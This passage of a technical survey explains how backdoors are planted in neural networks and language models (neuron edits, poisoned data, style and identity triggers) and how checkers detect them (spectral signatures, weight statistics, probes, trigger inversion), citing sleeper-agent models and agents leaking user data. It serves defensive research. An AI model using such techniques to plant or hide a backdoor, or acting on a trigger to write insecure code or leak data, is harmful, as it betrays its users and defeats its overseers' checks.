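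Zeng and colleagues rewrote dormant neurons so that their gates open only when the trigger is present. Each edited neuron pushes the model toward one token of the attacker's command. The first neuron produces the first token, which joins the text and helps open the second neuron's gate, and so on. A seven-token command takes about seven neurons. The trigger can be anywhere in the preceding text, because earlier layers carry information about it forward.

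In a model with 8 billion parameters, seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in the block produced the command on 98.8% of triggered test cases and on none of the clean ones. Zeng and colleagues set the weights using only 23 example runs. If the model's hidden vectors have 4,096 entries, which is common at this size, the edit changes about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total. They call a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, "equally vulnerable", but their figures for it are lower, at 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. They report that an AI agent, Claude Code, came up with the idea of chaining dormant neurons on its own.

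*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, but that a stolen account or a compromised storage system could give an attacker the necessary access. Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed too. A detector that had no clean copy of the model flagged 91.4% of models edited this way and 9.7% of unedited ones. Detection is much easier with the original weights, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while this edit changes a few by a lot.

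An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks with an extra path that responds to a trigger and passes a signal to the output. The path is part of the program, so it remains even if the victim retrains the network from scratch on clean data. But code is easier to read than weights, and a reviewer who compares the program with a standard design has a reasonable chance of noticing the extra path.

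### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed token or string that ordinary text never contains. Hu and colleagues used a row of unusual punctuation marks. The attacker has to get the string into the model's input, for instance by putting it on a web page that an agent will read. The model's behavior can depend closely on the exact string. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a similar-looking string usually had no effect, so someone searching for the trigger may come close and see nothing unusual.

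A trigger made of ordinary words or characters attracts less attention, and sometimes the attacker doesn't have to put it in the model's input. One example in *Lazare, veni foras* is the date 2027-01-01, which will appear in a computer's terminal on that day.

AISLE distinguishes fixed-token triggers from concept triggers, which are properties of the input such as its topic, date, author or codebase. The model in *Sleeper Agents* wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Many wordings can activate a backdoor with a concept trigger, so searching the training data for one repeated string will not find it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* mentions that researchers have already used such triggers to make agents leak their users' data through tool calls.

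A trigger can be a named entity, which falls between a fixed string and a concept. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers all contained the name "anthropic", and the backdoor worked about as well on paths missing from the poisoned training data (92.0%) as on paths included in it (92.2%). The model had learned to respond to the name regardless of the rest of the path. This trigger also makes the attack targeted, since such paths mostly appear on one company's computers.

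A trigger can also be a writing style. In *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi and colleagues rewrote sentences in styles such as those of the Bible or poetry, and the attack's success rate could exceed 90%. This trigger requires no particular word, so a filter for suspicious words would miss it.

When the trigger is the speaker's identity, the backdoor works for one person or organization and stays hidden from everyone else. A language model cannot directly identify who is typing, so in practice the trigger is some evidence of identity, such as a name in the instructions, an email address or a habit of phrasing. The trigger can also be the software around the model. Syros and colleagues found that an attacker can restrict a backdoor to one coding program or let it work in several. A backdoor they trained using Claude Code worked there in 91–97% of trials. Without any adjustment, it also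 worked in 74–77% of trials with a second program and 37–63% with a third.

Some backdoors appear only after someone else has trained the model further. In a mild case, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models rarely produced the command straight after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor emerged. *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025) produces this effect deliberately, with models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on ordinary data. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) plants a backdoor that is dormant in a large model but becomes active in a small model trained to imitate it, a process called distillation. Even a perfect test of the original model's behavior would miss these backdoors, so a checker has to test again after every round of training.

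### Why training picks up the rule

A classifier with two weights can show why so little poisoned data can work. It computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and outputs $+1$ if it is positive and $-1$ otherwise. In the clean data, $x_1$ always equals the correct output and $x_2$ is always 0. The trigger sets $x_2$ to 1, and the attacker wants the classifier to output $+1$ whenever the trigger is present.

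Training on clean data brings $w_1$ to 1. A triggered input with $x_1 = -1$ then has the score $-1 + w_2$, so the backdoor works when $w_2$ exceeds 1. Changing $w_2$ doesn't affect the scores of clean inputs, because for them it is multiplied by zero.

Now let gradient descent learn from one example at a time, with half the squared difference between score and answer as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient for $w_2$ contains the factor $x_2$, so clean examples never move it. Each poisoned example ($x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 1$, answer $+1$) adds $0.01\,(2 - w_2)$, provided that enough clean examples have come in between to return $w_1$ to 1. After $k$ poisoned examples,

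$$w_2 = 2\,(1 - 0.99^k),$$

which first exceeds 1 at $k = 69$. It makes no difference whether the training set also holds a hundred thousand clean examples or a hundred billion. Further clean training never removes the backdoor either, which is roughly what happened when Syros and colleagues continued training on clean tasks. In a real network the same weights serve many purposes, so clean training can erode a backdoor somewhat, as Souly and colleagues observed.

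The example works because the classifier has a spare weight that the clean data does not constrain. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, presents a measure of such spare room, which Manoj developed with Avrim Blum and which they call memorization capacity. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of functions that training could produce, $P$ the distribution of clean inputs and $h^*$ the function that gives the right answers. The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, nonempty sets of inputs $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ with the following property: for every way of assigning an answer $b_i$ to each set, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

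$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x) = h^*(x)] = 1 .$$

In words, it counts how many groups of inputs a model could answer in any way at all without ever making a mistake on clean data. (It is a different quantity from the 3.6 bits per parameter that a language model can store.)

In the two-weight example, the triggered inputs form one such set. They all get the answer $+1$ when $w_2 = 2$ and $-1$ when $w_2 = -2$, so the capacity is at least 1. With ten unused inputs instead of one, the model would have room for at least ten independent backdoors. If the clean data filled the whole plane, any tilt of the boundary between the two answers would misclassify some clean inputs, so the capacity would be zero.

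Manoj and Blum proved that this capacity determines whether an attack is possible. If the sets the attacker can reach with the available triggers have a capacity of at least 1, some trigger allows a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact, but no such backdoor exists if the capacity is zero.

The number of poisoned examples follows from an argument like the ones used for test sets. Suppose that training fits all of its examples, including $m$ triggered ones drawn at random, and that $\mathcal{H}$ is finite. The chance that the resulting model fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of new triggered inputs is at most $|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the attacker needs

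$$m \ge \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, and the amount of clean data does not appear. The attacker benefits from generalization just as the developer does. As an estimate, though, the bound is useless. For models that compress to one kilobyte and a success rate of 90%, it asks for more than 55,000 poisoned examples, and real attacks get by with hundreds. It also assumes that training fits every example, which pretraining on web text does not do.

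### Learned features and weaker triggers

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, look for the answer in the way networks adapt their internal features to the data. They study a single neuron,

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c,$$

which adds to a linear classifier the square of one feature, $u\cdot x$. The clean inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. The attacker takes a share $\rho$ of one class, shifts those inputs a distance $\alpha$ in a chosen direction, and gives them the label of the other class. The question is how large $\alpha$, the strength of the trigger, must be for a given $\rho$.

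With $\beta = 0$ the classifier is linear. The poison tilts $w$ toward the trigger by an amount proportional to $\rho\alpha$, and a triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ out in that direction, so the effect on its score grows like $\rho\alpha^2$. With the squared feature, training sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\rho\alpha^2$, and a triggered input multiplies it by another $\alpha^2$, which makes $\rho\alpha^4$. Keeping the effect constant as the poison becomes rarer therefore requires

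$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \rho^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}} \propto \rho^{-1/4}.$$

Take a clean classifier that is 93% accurate and an attacker who wants an ASR of 90%. In units of the ordinary variation within a class, the formulas give these trigger strengths:

| Poisoned share of the class | Linear classifier | With the learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

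The loss in clean accuracy is proportional to $\rho^2$, which is negligible in both cases. A linear model of the danger therefore greatly overestimates how visible the trigger must be when poison is rare.

The theory fits the experiments only in part. In their main analysis, Seddik and Seddik set the neuron's feature direction to the best one for detecting the trigger instead of learning it, although they found that gradient descent gets 60–95% of the way there. Their main tests on image datasets used artificial points drawn from bell curves fitted to the images. They also trained an actual network, once with frozen features and once with trainable ones, and the network with trainable features needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate.

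They also say the result explains why Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, but it does so only partly. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same while the clean data grows twentyfold, $\rho$ falls by a factor of 20, and the formula requires a trigger about 2.1 times as strong. A linear model would need a trigger 4.5 times as strong, so feature learning helps, but Souly and colleagues did not have to strengthen the trigger at all.

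A better explanation may be that, in the same formula, the required $\alpha$ is also proportional to the variation of the clean data in the direction of the trigger. (The paper's text describes a smaller $\alpha$ as enough in directions of large variation, but its equations give the opposite.) In the two-weight classifier, the clean data doesn't vary in that direction at all, so even a tiny trigger works at any poison rate. A string that never occurs in normal text is probably close to this case.

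Unusual triggers are not always the strongest. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, with the same share of poisoned data, the company name in a file path reached 92.7% and the row of rare punctuation marks only 10.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the path was part of the user's own request, while the punctuation was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. The agent may have ignored that text as irrelevant, and neither theory accounts for this possibility.

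## Looking for traces of a backdoor in training data, weights and activations

In a poisoned training set, the trigger determines the label of each poisoned example, while clean examples with that label have it because of their ordinary content. A network that has learned both rules processes the two groups differently, and this difference can leave traces in its features, weights and activations.

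### Outliers in the training data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give a method for someone who has the training data but doesn't know the trigger or the target class:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. For each class, run its training examples through the network and record their features, the activations in a late layer, as vectors $r_1, \ldots, r_n$.
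3. Center the vectors by subtracting their average $\bar r$ from each.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the centered vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix they form.
5. Give each example the score $\big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as could plausibly be poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

The method works because poison stretches a class in one direction. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, that clean and poisoned features each have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction around their own average, and that $\Delta$ is the difference between the two averages. The variance of the whole class along $\Delta$ is then

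$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

If 5% of the examples are poisoned and the poisoned and clean averages are $10\sigma$ apart, the variance is $5.75\sigma^2$ along $\Delta$ and $\sigma^2$ in directions at right angles to it, so $v$ points along $\Delta$. A poisoned example scores about $91\sigma^2$ on average and a clean one about $1.25\sigma^2$. With 0.1% poison at the same distance, the variance along $\Delta$ is only $1.10\sigma^2$, and ordinary differences among the clean examples could easily produce more variance in another direction.

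Tran and colleagues prove that some cutoff on the score misclassifies less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group whenever $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This worst-case guarantee requires a distance $\|\Delta\|$ of about $11\sigma$ for 5% poison and $77\sigma$ for 0.1%. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but rare poison is harder to find.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabeled images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were small shapes or single pixels. In their main results, ASR was between 74% and 99.9% before the removal. After retraining, it was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but these were too few to sustain the backdoor, and ASR fell to 2.0%. For one pair of classes it was still 8.3% after retraining, but nearly all of this was ordinary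 confusion between the classes, since the rate for a clean network was 8.0%. The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poisoned images, because images of one class differ too much from each other.

The checker has to guess an upper limit on the amount of poison, and the method removes examples from every class. With a limit of 250, it discards 375 images from each of ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 are clean. Removing them hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, but would be a greater loss in a dataset with few examples of each kind. A limit of 5% may also be far above what an attacker needs. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, and every attack in the paper reached an ASR of 100%, even with 1% poison.

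Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples by splitting each class into two groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) takes the last hidden layer's activations for all examples of a class, reduces them to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. In a poisoned class, one cluster should hold most of the poisoned examples. But k-means also returns two clusters for a clean class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the checker also needs to measure how distinct the clusters are. The same survey notes that features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that clustering also fails on trigger-like weaknesses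 that no attacker planted.

A recent version can identify the trigger itself. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that many networks are piecewise linear. For any one input $x$, the raw output is therefore a weighted sum of the input's entries, in which entry $j$ contributes $\phi_j = \beta_j x_j$. The method clusters the examples by these contributions and compares each cluster's averages with those of the largest cluster. Poisoned examples should form a cluster in which the trigger's entry contributes an unusual amount.

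The method was tested on a small network of about 10,500 weights that labels records of network traffic as harmless or malicious. The backdoor used a packet's time-to-live value, and having the trigger in 1% of the examples was enough. A person still has to decide whether a suspicious entry is a backdoor or a strong but legitimate clue. The method also fails if the checker's data does not contain the trigger, so someone who has only clean test data cannot use it.

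*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) observed that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, presumably because one fixed pattern predicts the label every time, while real categories take many features to recognize. Someone checking the data can therefore stop training after a few passes, rank the examples by loss and inspect those with the lowest. Easy clean examples will also have low loss, so a low loss alone doesn't show that an example is poisoned.

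These methods are hard to apply to the pretraining data of a language model. Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare examples within a class, and web text has no classes. Models usually see each document only once or a few times, so there is little of a learning curve to track for each document. The 250 documents that were enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters write gibberish made up 0.00016% of its training data. At that share, the condition on $\|\Delta\|$ would require the poisoned features to lie nearly $2{,}000\sigma$ from the clean ones.

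### Statistics of the weights

Someone who receives only a finished model can try weight analysis, which examines the parameters without running the model. The checker collects example models, some clean and some backdoored, and computes statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values. An ordinary classifier is then trained to recognize backdoored models from these statistics. The method is fast and doesn't require guessing the trigger, but the example models have to resemble the suspect model.

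Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, which IARPA announced in 2019 and described in a final report in January 2026. TrojAI ran a series of challenge rounds, each devoted to one kind of task. Reese and colleagues explain that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models, about half of them with trojans, and published some as examples. The competing teams never saw the test models, so they could not solve the cases by hand. They submitted detection programs, which NIST ran on its own machines with no internet connection, and got back only results and logs.

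Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could still overfit to the test models by trial and error. NIST held back another set of models to measure this. The tasks ranged from recognizing images and malware to playing simple games, and the largest models were language models with 9 billion parameters. Some later rounds scored repair instead of detection.

TrojAI also had to change how it scored detectors. It first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Teams responded by adjusting and capping their detectors' probabilities, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. The program then switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

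Two weight-analysis methods took part in four of the same rounds. One fed layer statistics to a classifier. The other, a linear method, subtracted a reference model's weights, put the differences in one long list, selected up to 1,000 informative ones and fitted a logistic regression to them. The table shows the AUCs of both methods and the best result that the linear method's developers list for any other method.

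| Round | Layer statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, simulated games | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, simulated games | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis was nearly perfect in some rounds and close to guessing in others. Results varied even among the malware rounds, where layer statistics reached 0.99 in two and 0.72 in a third. A checker who read only the good results could not tell whether weight analysis would work on a new model.

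Weights are hard to compare across networks because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged but moves the weights to other places in the list. Networks trained from different random starts therefore have no common order. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes the problem. On models from a 2022 detection contest, it raised the linear method's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of traffic signs. But sorting discards the position of each weight, which is useful when the models all started from the same pretrained network and their positions do correspond. For such models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another.

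### Why large models hide backdoors better

For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a trigger sets $n$ of a neuron's inputs to 1, and the backdoor has to raise the neuron's weighted sum by 1. Each of the $n$ weights then has to rise by only $1/n$. Designers usually give such weights an initial spread of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the sums at a reasonable size. The change is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the ordinary spread, or 10% for 100 inputs and 1% for 10,000.

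Spare capacity matters as well as size, since a large network with an easy task can store the backdoor in weights it barely uses. Reese and colleagues also warn that other factors affect the comparison across sizes. Larger models have more weights to compute statistics from, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid overfitting, and backdoors may show up more clearly in some architectures than in others.

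Language models show the same trend. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. The cutoff that worked at one size did not work at the other, so a checker could not simply calibrate the detector on small models and apply it to a large one.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

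When the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the checker can subtract the original weights and study only the change. For one weight matrix, the change $\Delta W$ breaks down into a sum of simple parts,

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots .$$

Each part moves the output along $u_i$ when the input to the matrix points along $v_i$, with a strength set by $\sigma_i$. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) argues that if fine-tuning made a group of neurons push the model toward some behavior, one of the strongest parts should have a $v_i$ that selects those neurons and a $u_i$ that points toward the behavior. The paper takes the four strongest $u_i$ from each of two matrices per layer and lists the words they make more likely, which a person or another model can read.

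An earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, uses the same vectors to monitor a model while it runs. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of the prompts that set off a backdoor, with at most 1% false alarms. Such monitoring could help a company that operates a model, but it catches a backdoor only once someone uses the trigger.

A detector that classifies a whole model usually needs examples of what to look for. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviews a one-page summary of the weight change. The paper describes TRACE, a weights-only method that compares a suspect change with harmful and harmless reference changes. TRACE needed backdoored references to detect backdoors with triggers, and even then its average AUC was 0.72.

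Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) propose a different comparison in *BackFlush*, based on their observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. They make up new triggers and responses, measure the loss of the suspect model and a clean model on these examples, and flag the suspect if its loss is lower by more than a set margin. They describe the method as independent of clean reference models, but this test uses one. It also compares losses at the start of training rather than how fast the models learn. Harmless fine-tuning could lower the starting loss too, so a checker would want to see how much that loss varies among several clean models before trusting the margin.

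### Probes that already know the trigger

A model's activations can reveal that a backdoor is active even when its weights look normal. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. To build one from a difference of means, the checker runs the model on some inputs that activate the backdoor and some that do not, and records the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer for the last token of each input. With $\mu_1$ as the average vector when the backdoor is active and $\mu_0$ as the average otherwise, the probe is

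$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h .$$

Suppose each layer has only two activations, with $\mu_1 = (3, 1)$ and $\mu_0 = (1, 1)$. Then $w = (2, 0)$, and the point halfway between the averages scores 4. A new input with $h = (2.8, 5)$ scores 5.6, so the probe classifies the backdoor as active. The second activation is unusually high, but it doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

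TrojAI's evaluators built such probes for 40 language models that NIST had trained with fixed trigger phrases and fixed target texts. They inserted the trigger into half of a set of ordinary questions and cut off the text after it. An input counted as active only if the model wrote the target text within the next 50 tokens. They trained a separate probe after every layer and took the best one for each trojan. These best probes had a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935.

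The gap between the median and the mean comes almost entirely from how NIST trained the trojans. The best AUC averaged 0.998 where the target text always came directly after the trigger, and 0.865 where it could come anywhere later. This makes sense, because only a model that has to start the target text with the next token must already represent it at the end of the trigger. The placement of the target text also explains most of the correlation of about 0.8 between a trojan's ASR and how easy it was to detect, since the correlation was only 0.48 and −0.20 within the two groups.

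Detectability rose over the first few layers, commonly peaked near layer 4 of 32 and then stayed about level. To check that the probes were not just detecting the last word of the trigger, the evaluators added that word alone to the clean inputs. Probes on the model's input layer then performed at chance, but the best probes from later layers were as accurate as before. Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the results, though probably only slightly when most later layers score about the same.

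The more serious limitation is that the evaluators needed to know the trigger to make the active inputs, and the target text to label them. A checker who knows both has already found the backdoor, and if the trigger is a fixed phrase, a plain text search could replace the probe. The experiment shows that the activations contain a clear signal, but not that someone could find that signal without the trigger.

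In April 2024, Anthropic reported a probe that can be built without knowing the trigger. It tested the probe on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger was present. The researchers used generic pairs of exchanges, such as a model answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They built the probe from the difference between the activations for the two answers. Projecting the activations on new prompts onto this difference predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when the models would misbehave.

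This is a stronger kind of result than TrojAI's, but it covers a narrower range of backdoors. The probe works only if the model represents its target behavior as something like danger, which a model that switches languages or favors one company's product may not do. The test models were also made for research, and their training may have made the signal unusually clear. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, later examined more broadly whether probes trained on simple examples of honesty and deception can detect deception reliably.

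### How a trigger acts inside a language model

If a backdoor uses its own neurons, a checker could look for parts of the model that stay inactive on normal text. Backdoors made by editing a few dormant neurons are like this, but those learned from data may not be. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that three particular Latin words make the models continue an English text in French or German.

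Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. The researchers used activation patching to find which heads carry the trigger's effect. They ran a model on a prompt with three meaningless Latin words similar to the trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing English contexts with French or German ones, to find the heads that normally set the output language.

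For each model and language, the two searches shared three to six of their ten strongest heads. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43, whereas chance would give less than 0.01. The backdoor largely reused components that the model already used to choose a language.

A detector that searches for strange, isolated components could therefore miss a backdoor like this. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads that control a behavior of concern, but this requires knowing which behavior to worry about. They also found that information about the trigger was combined between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. TrojAI's layer 4 of 32, at 12.5%, falls in the same range, although those trojans were quite different. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse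 existing components in the same way.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes the French trigger's path in more detail. In the 8-billion-parameter model, early attention heads combine the three trigger words at the position of the last one. The signal then passes through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes miss, and the final layer turns it into French words. Disrupting the signal at the last trigger word weakens the backdoor but can also damage the model's normal abilities, so the researchers looked for a smaller target.

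They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a long list:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j d_j .$$

Each $j$ indexes a feature with direction $d_j$ and strength $h_j$, and training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given input. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable thing. Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then tested whether these features controlled the behavior by setting them to zero on triggered prompts and adding their directions to prompts without a trigger.

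Many features that detected the trigger perfectly did not control the backdoor, which made the model respond in French. At layer 15, one feature in the output of the attention heads separated triggered prompts from the others without error, but adding its direction produced French in only 1% of cases, and removing the selected features did not suppress the backdoor. Features in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to, were much more useful for controlling it. In the best run, removing them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them produced French on 89% of untriggered prompts.

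For the German trigger, removing features at the same layer cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but in tests across all layers of the larger model, adding a feature produced German at most 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suspect that adding features rarely worked because less than 1% of the training text was German. Failing to induce a behavior by adding a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is unrelated to it.

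TrojAI's evaluators had less success with the same tool. They trained autoencoders for two question-answering models, one clean and one poisoned with the trigger word "playfully", and compared the features active in texts with and without that word. In several layers, the features differed more in the poisoned model than in the clean one, but this also happened with "talkative", a harmless control word. The evaluators therefore could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the backdoor.

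Someone checking a model for an unknown backdoor would have to train the autoencoder on text without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues tried this too, and some features still detected the trigger well or switched the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But they had selected those features using triggered prompts, which a checker who didn't know the trigger could not do. In the runs that switched languages best, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations had also lost much of the signal they wanted to study. Replacing the activations with this reconstruction cut the backdoor's success rate to 16% for French and zero for German before the researchers removed any feature.

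## Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates a backdoor, given only the model. A successful search provides direct evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can add the recovered trigger to ordinary inputs and see the behavior change. Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially for the larger models of the later rounds, though it takes much more computation than weight analysis. They consider the traditional methods infeasible for large language models because these models accept too many possible inputs.

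### The smallest patch that changes every answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned the search into an optimization problem for image classifiers. They describe a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the image $x$, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was:

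$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta .$$

For a class $y_t$, the method looks for a patch that turns clean images into that class while covering as little of them as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the network assigns the altered image to $y_t$. The term $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of covered pixels. Gradient descent changes only $m$ and $\Delta$, and the network's weights stay fixed. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during optimization so that the network assigns more than 99% of the altered images to $y_t$.

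Every class has such a patch, even in a clean network, because a large enough picture of a stop sign turns any image into a stop sign. In a backdoored network, the patch for the target class needs to be no larger than the trigger. The checker therefore runs the search once for each class and looks for a patch that is much smaller than the rest. If $s_i$ is the size of the patch for class $i$ and $\tilde s$ is the median size, the anomaly index is

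$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde s|}{1.4826\cdot \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \tilde s|}.$$

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the patches for seven classes cover 12, 70, 80, 85, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 85 and the median distance from it is 15, so the smallest patch has an index of $73/22.2 \approx 3.3$, while the next smallest has an index of 0.7.

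In tests on digits, traffic signs and faces, the highest index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for their clean counterparts. But in a backdoored face recognizer with 1,283 classes, the test flagged 23 harmless classes along with the real target. If the sizes were normally distributed, the test would flag about 29 classes by chance, although it flagged none in the clean version of that model. In four of the backdoored models, the recovered patch looked much like the real trigger and was in the same place. In the other two, which were backdoored by a different attack, the patch was in a different place and at most a sixth of the trigger's size, but it activated the backdoor just as well.

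The outlier test relies on the trigger being small and on few classes having one. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, it missed white squares larger than 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image, because the target class's patch was then no smaller than the others. It also became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small patches were no longer unusual, although the search still recovered every trigger. If a trigger works on only one class of input, the checker has to search every pair of classes. For the face recognizer, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. At that speed, searching every pair would take about 280 days.

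### Why text is harder to search

Gradient descent can search for an image trigger by changing pixel values in small steps that lower the loss. Text can't be changed in such small steps because it consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The gradient can still help choose which token to try next, but the estimate may be inaccurate because replacing a token is a large change and the gradient only measures the slope at the current one.

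A classifier also has few possible targets, while a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can produce about $3\times 10^{25}$ different five-token replies, too many for a checker to run a separate search for each.

A checker who knows which behavior to look for doesn't have to search over possible targets. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge is enough to reconstruct the trigger, using about 800 backdoored models built from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, adopt a very negative tone or disparage a particular person. The checker had the model's weights and knew which behavior to look for, but had no training data, reference model or hint of the trigger.

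Three searches guided by gradients never recovered the planted trigger. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient, adds five tokens to a harmful request. At each step it uses the gradient to pick promising replacement tokens, tries 256 of them and keeps the one that makes the reply most likely to begin with "Sure, here is". After up to 300 steps, it had usually found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it normally refuses, but never the trigger. Many inputs can make a language model produce the behavior, and the search accepts any of them.

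Hughes and colleagues did better with a much cruder method. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

According to the paper's abstract, this look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", but the trigger also has to work clearly better than random tokens. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In a model trained to stop refusing requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That is reasonable, but without a reference model, a checker would not know how easily a normal model can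 be manipulated.

They also propose a way to tell triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly the activations on input $x$ point in a direction associated with refusing. They calculate

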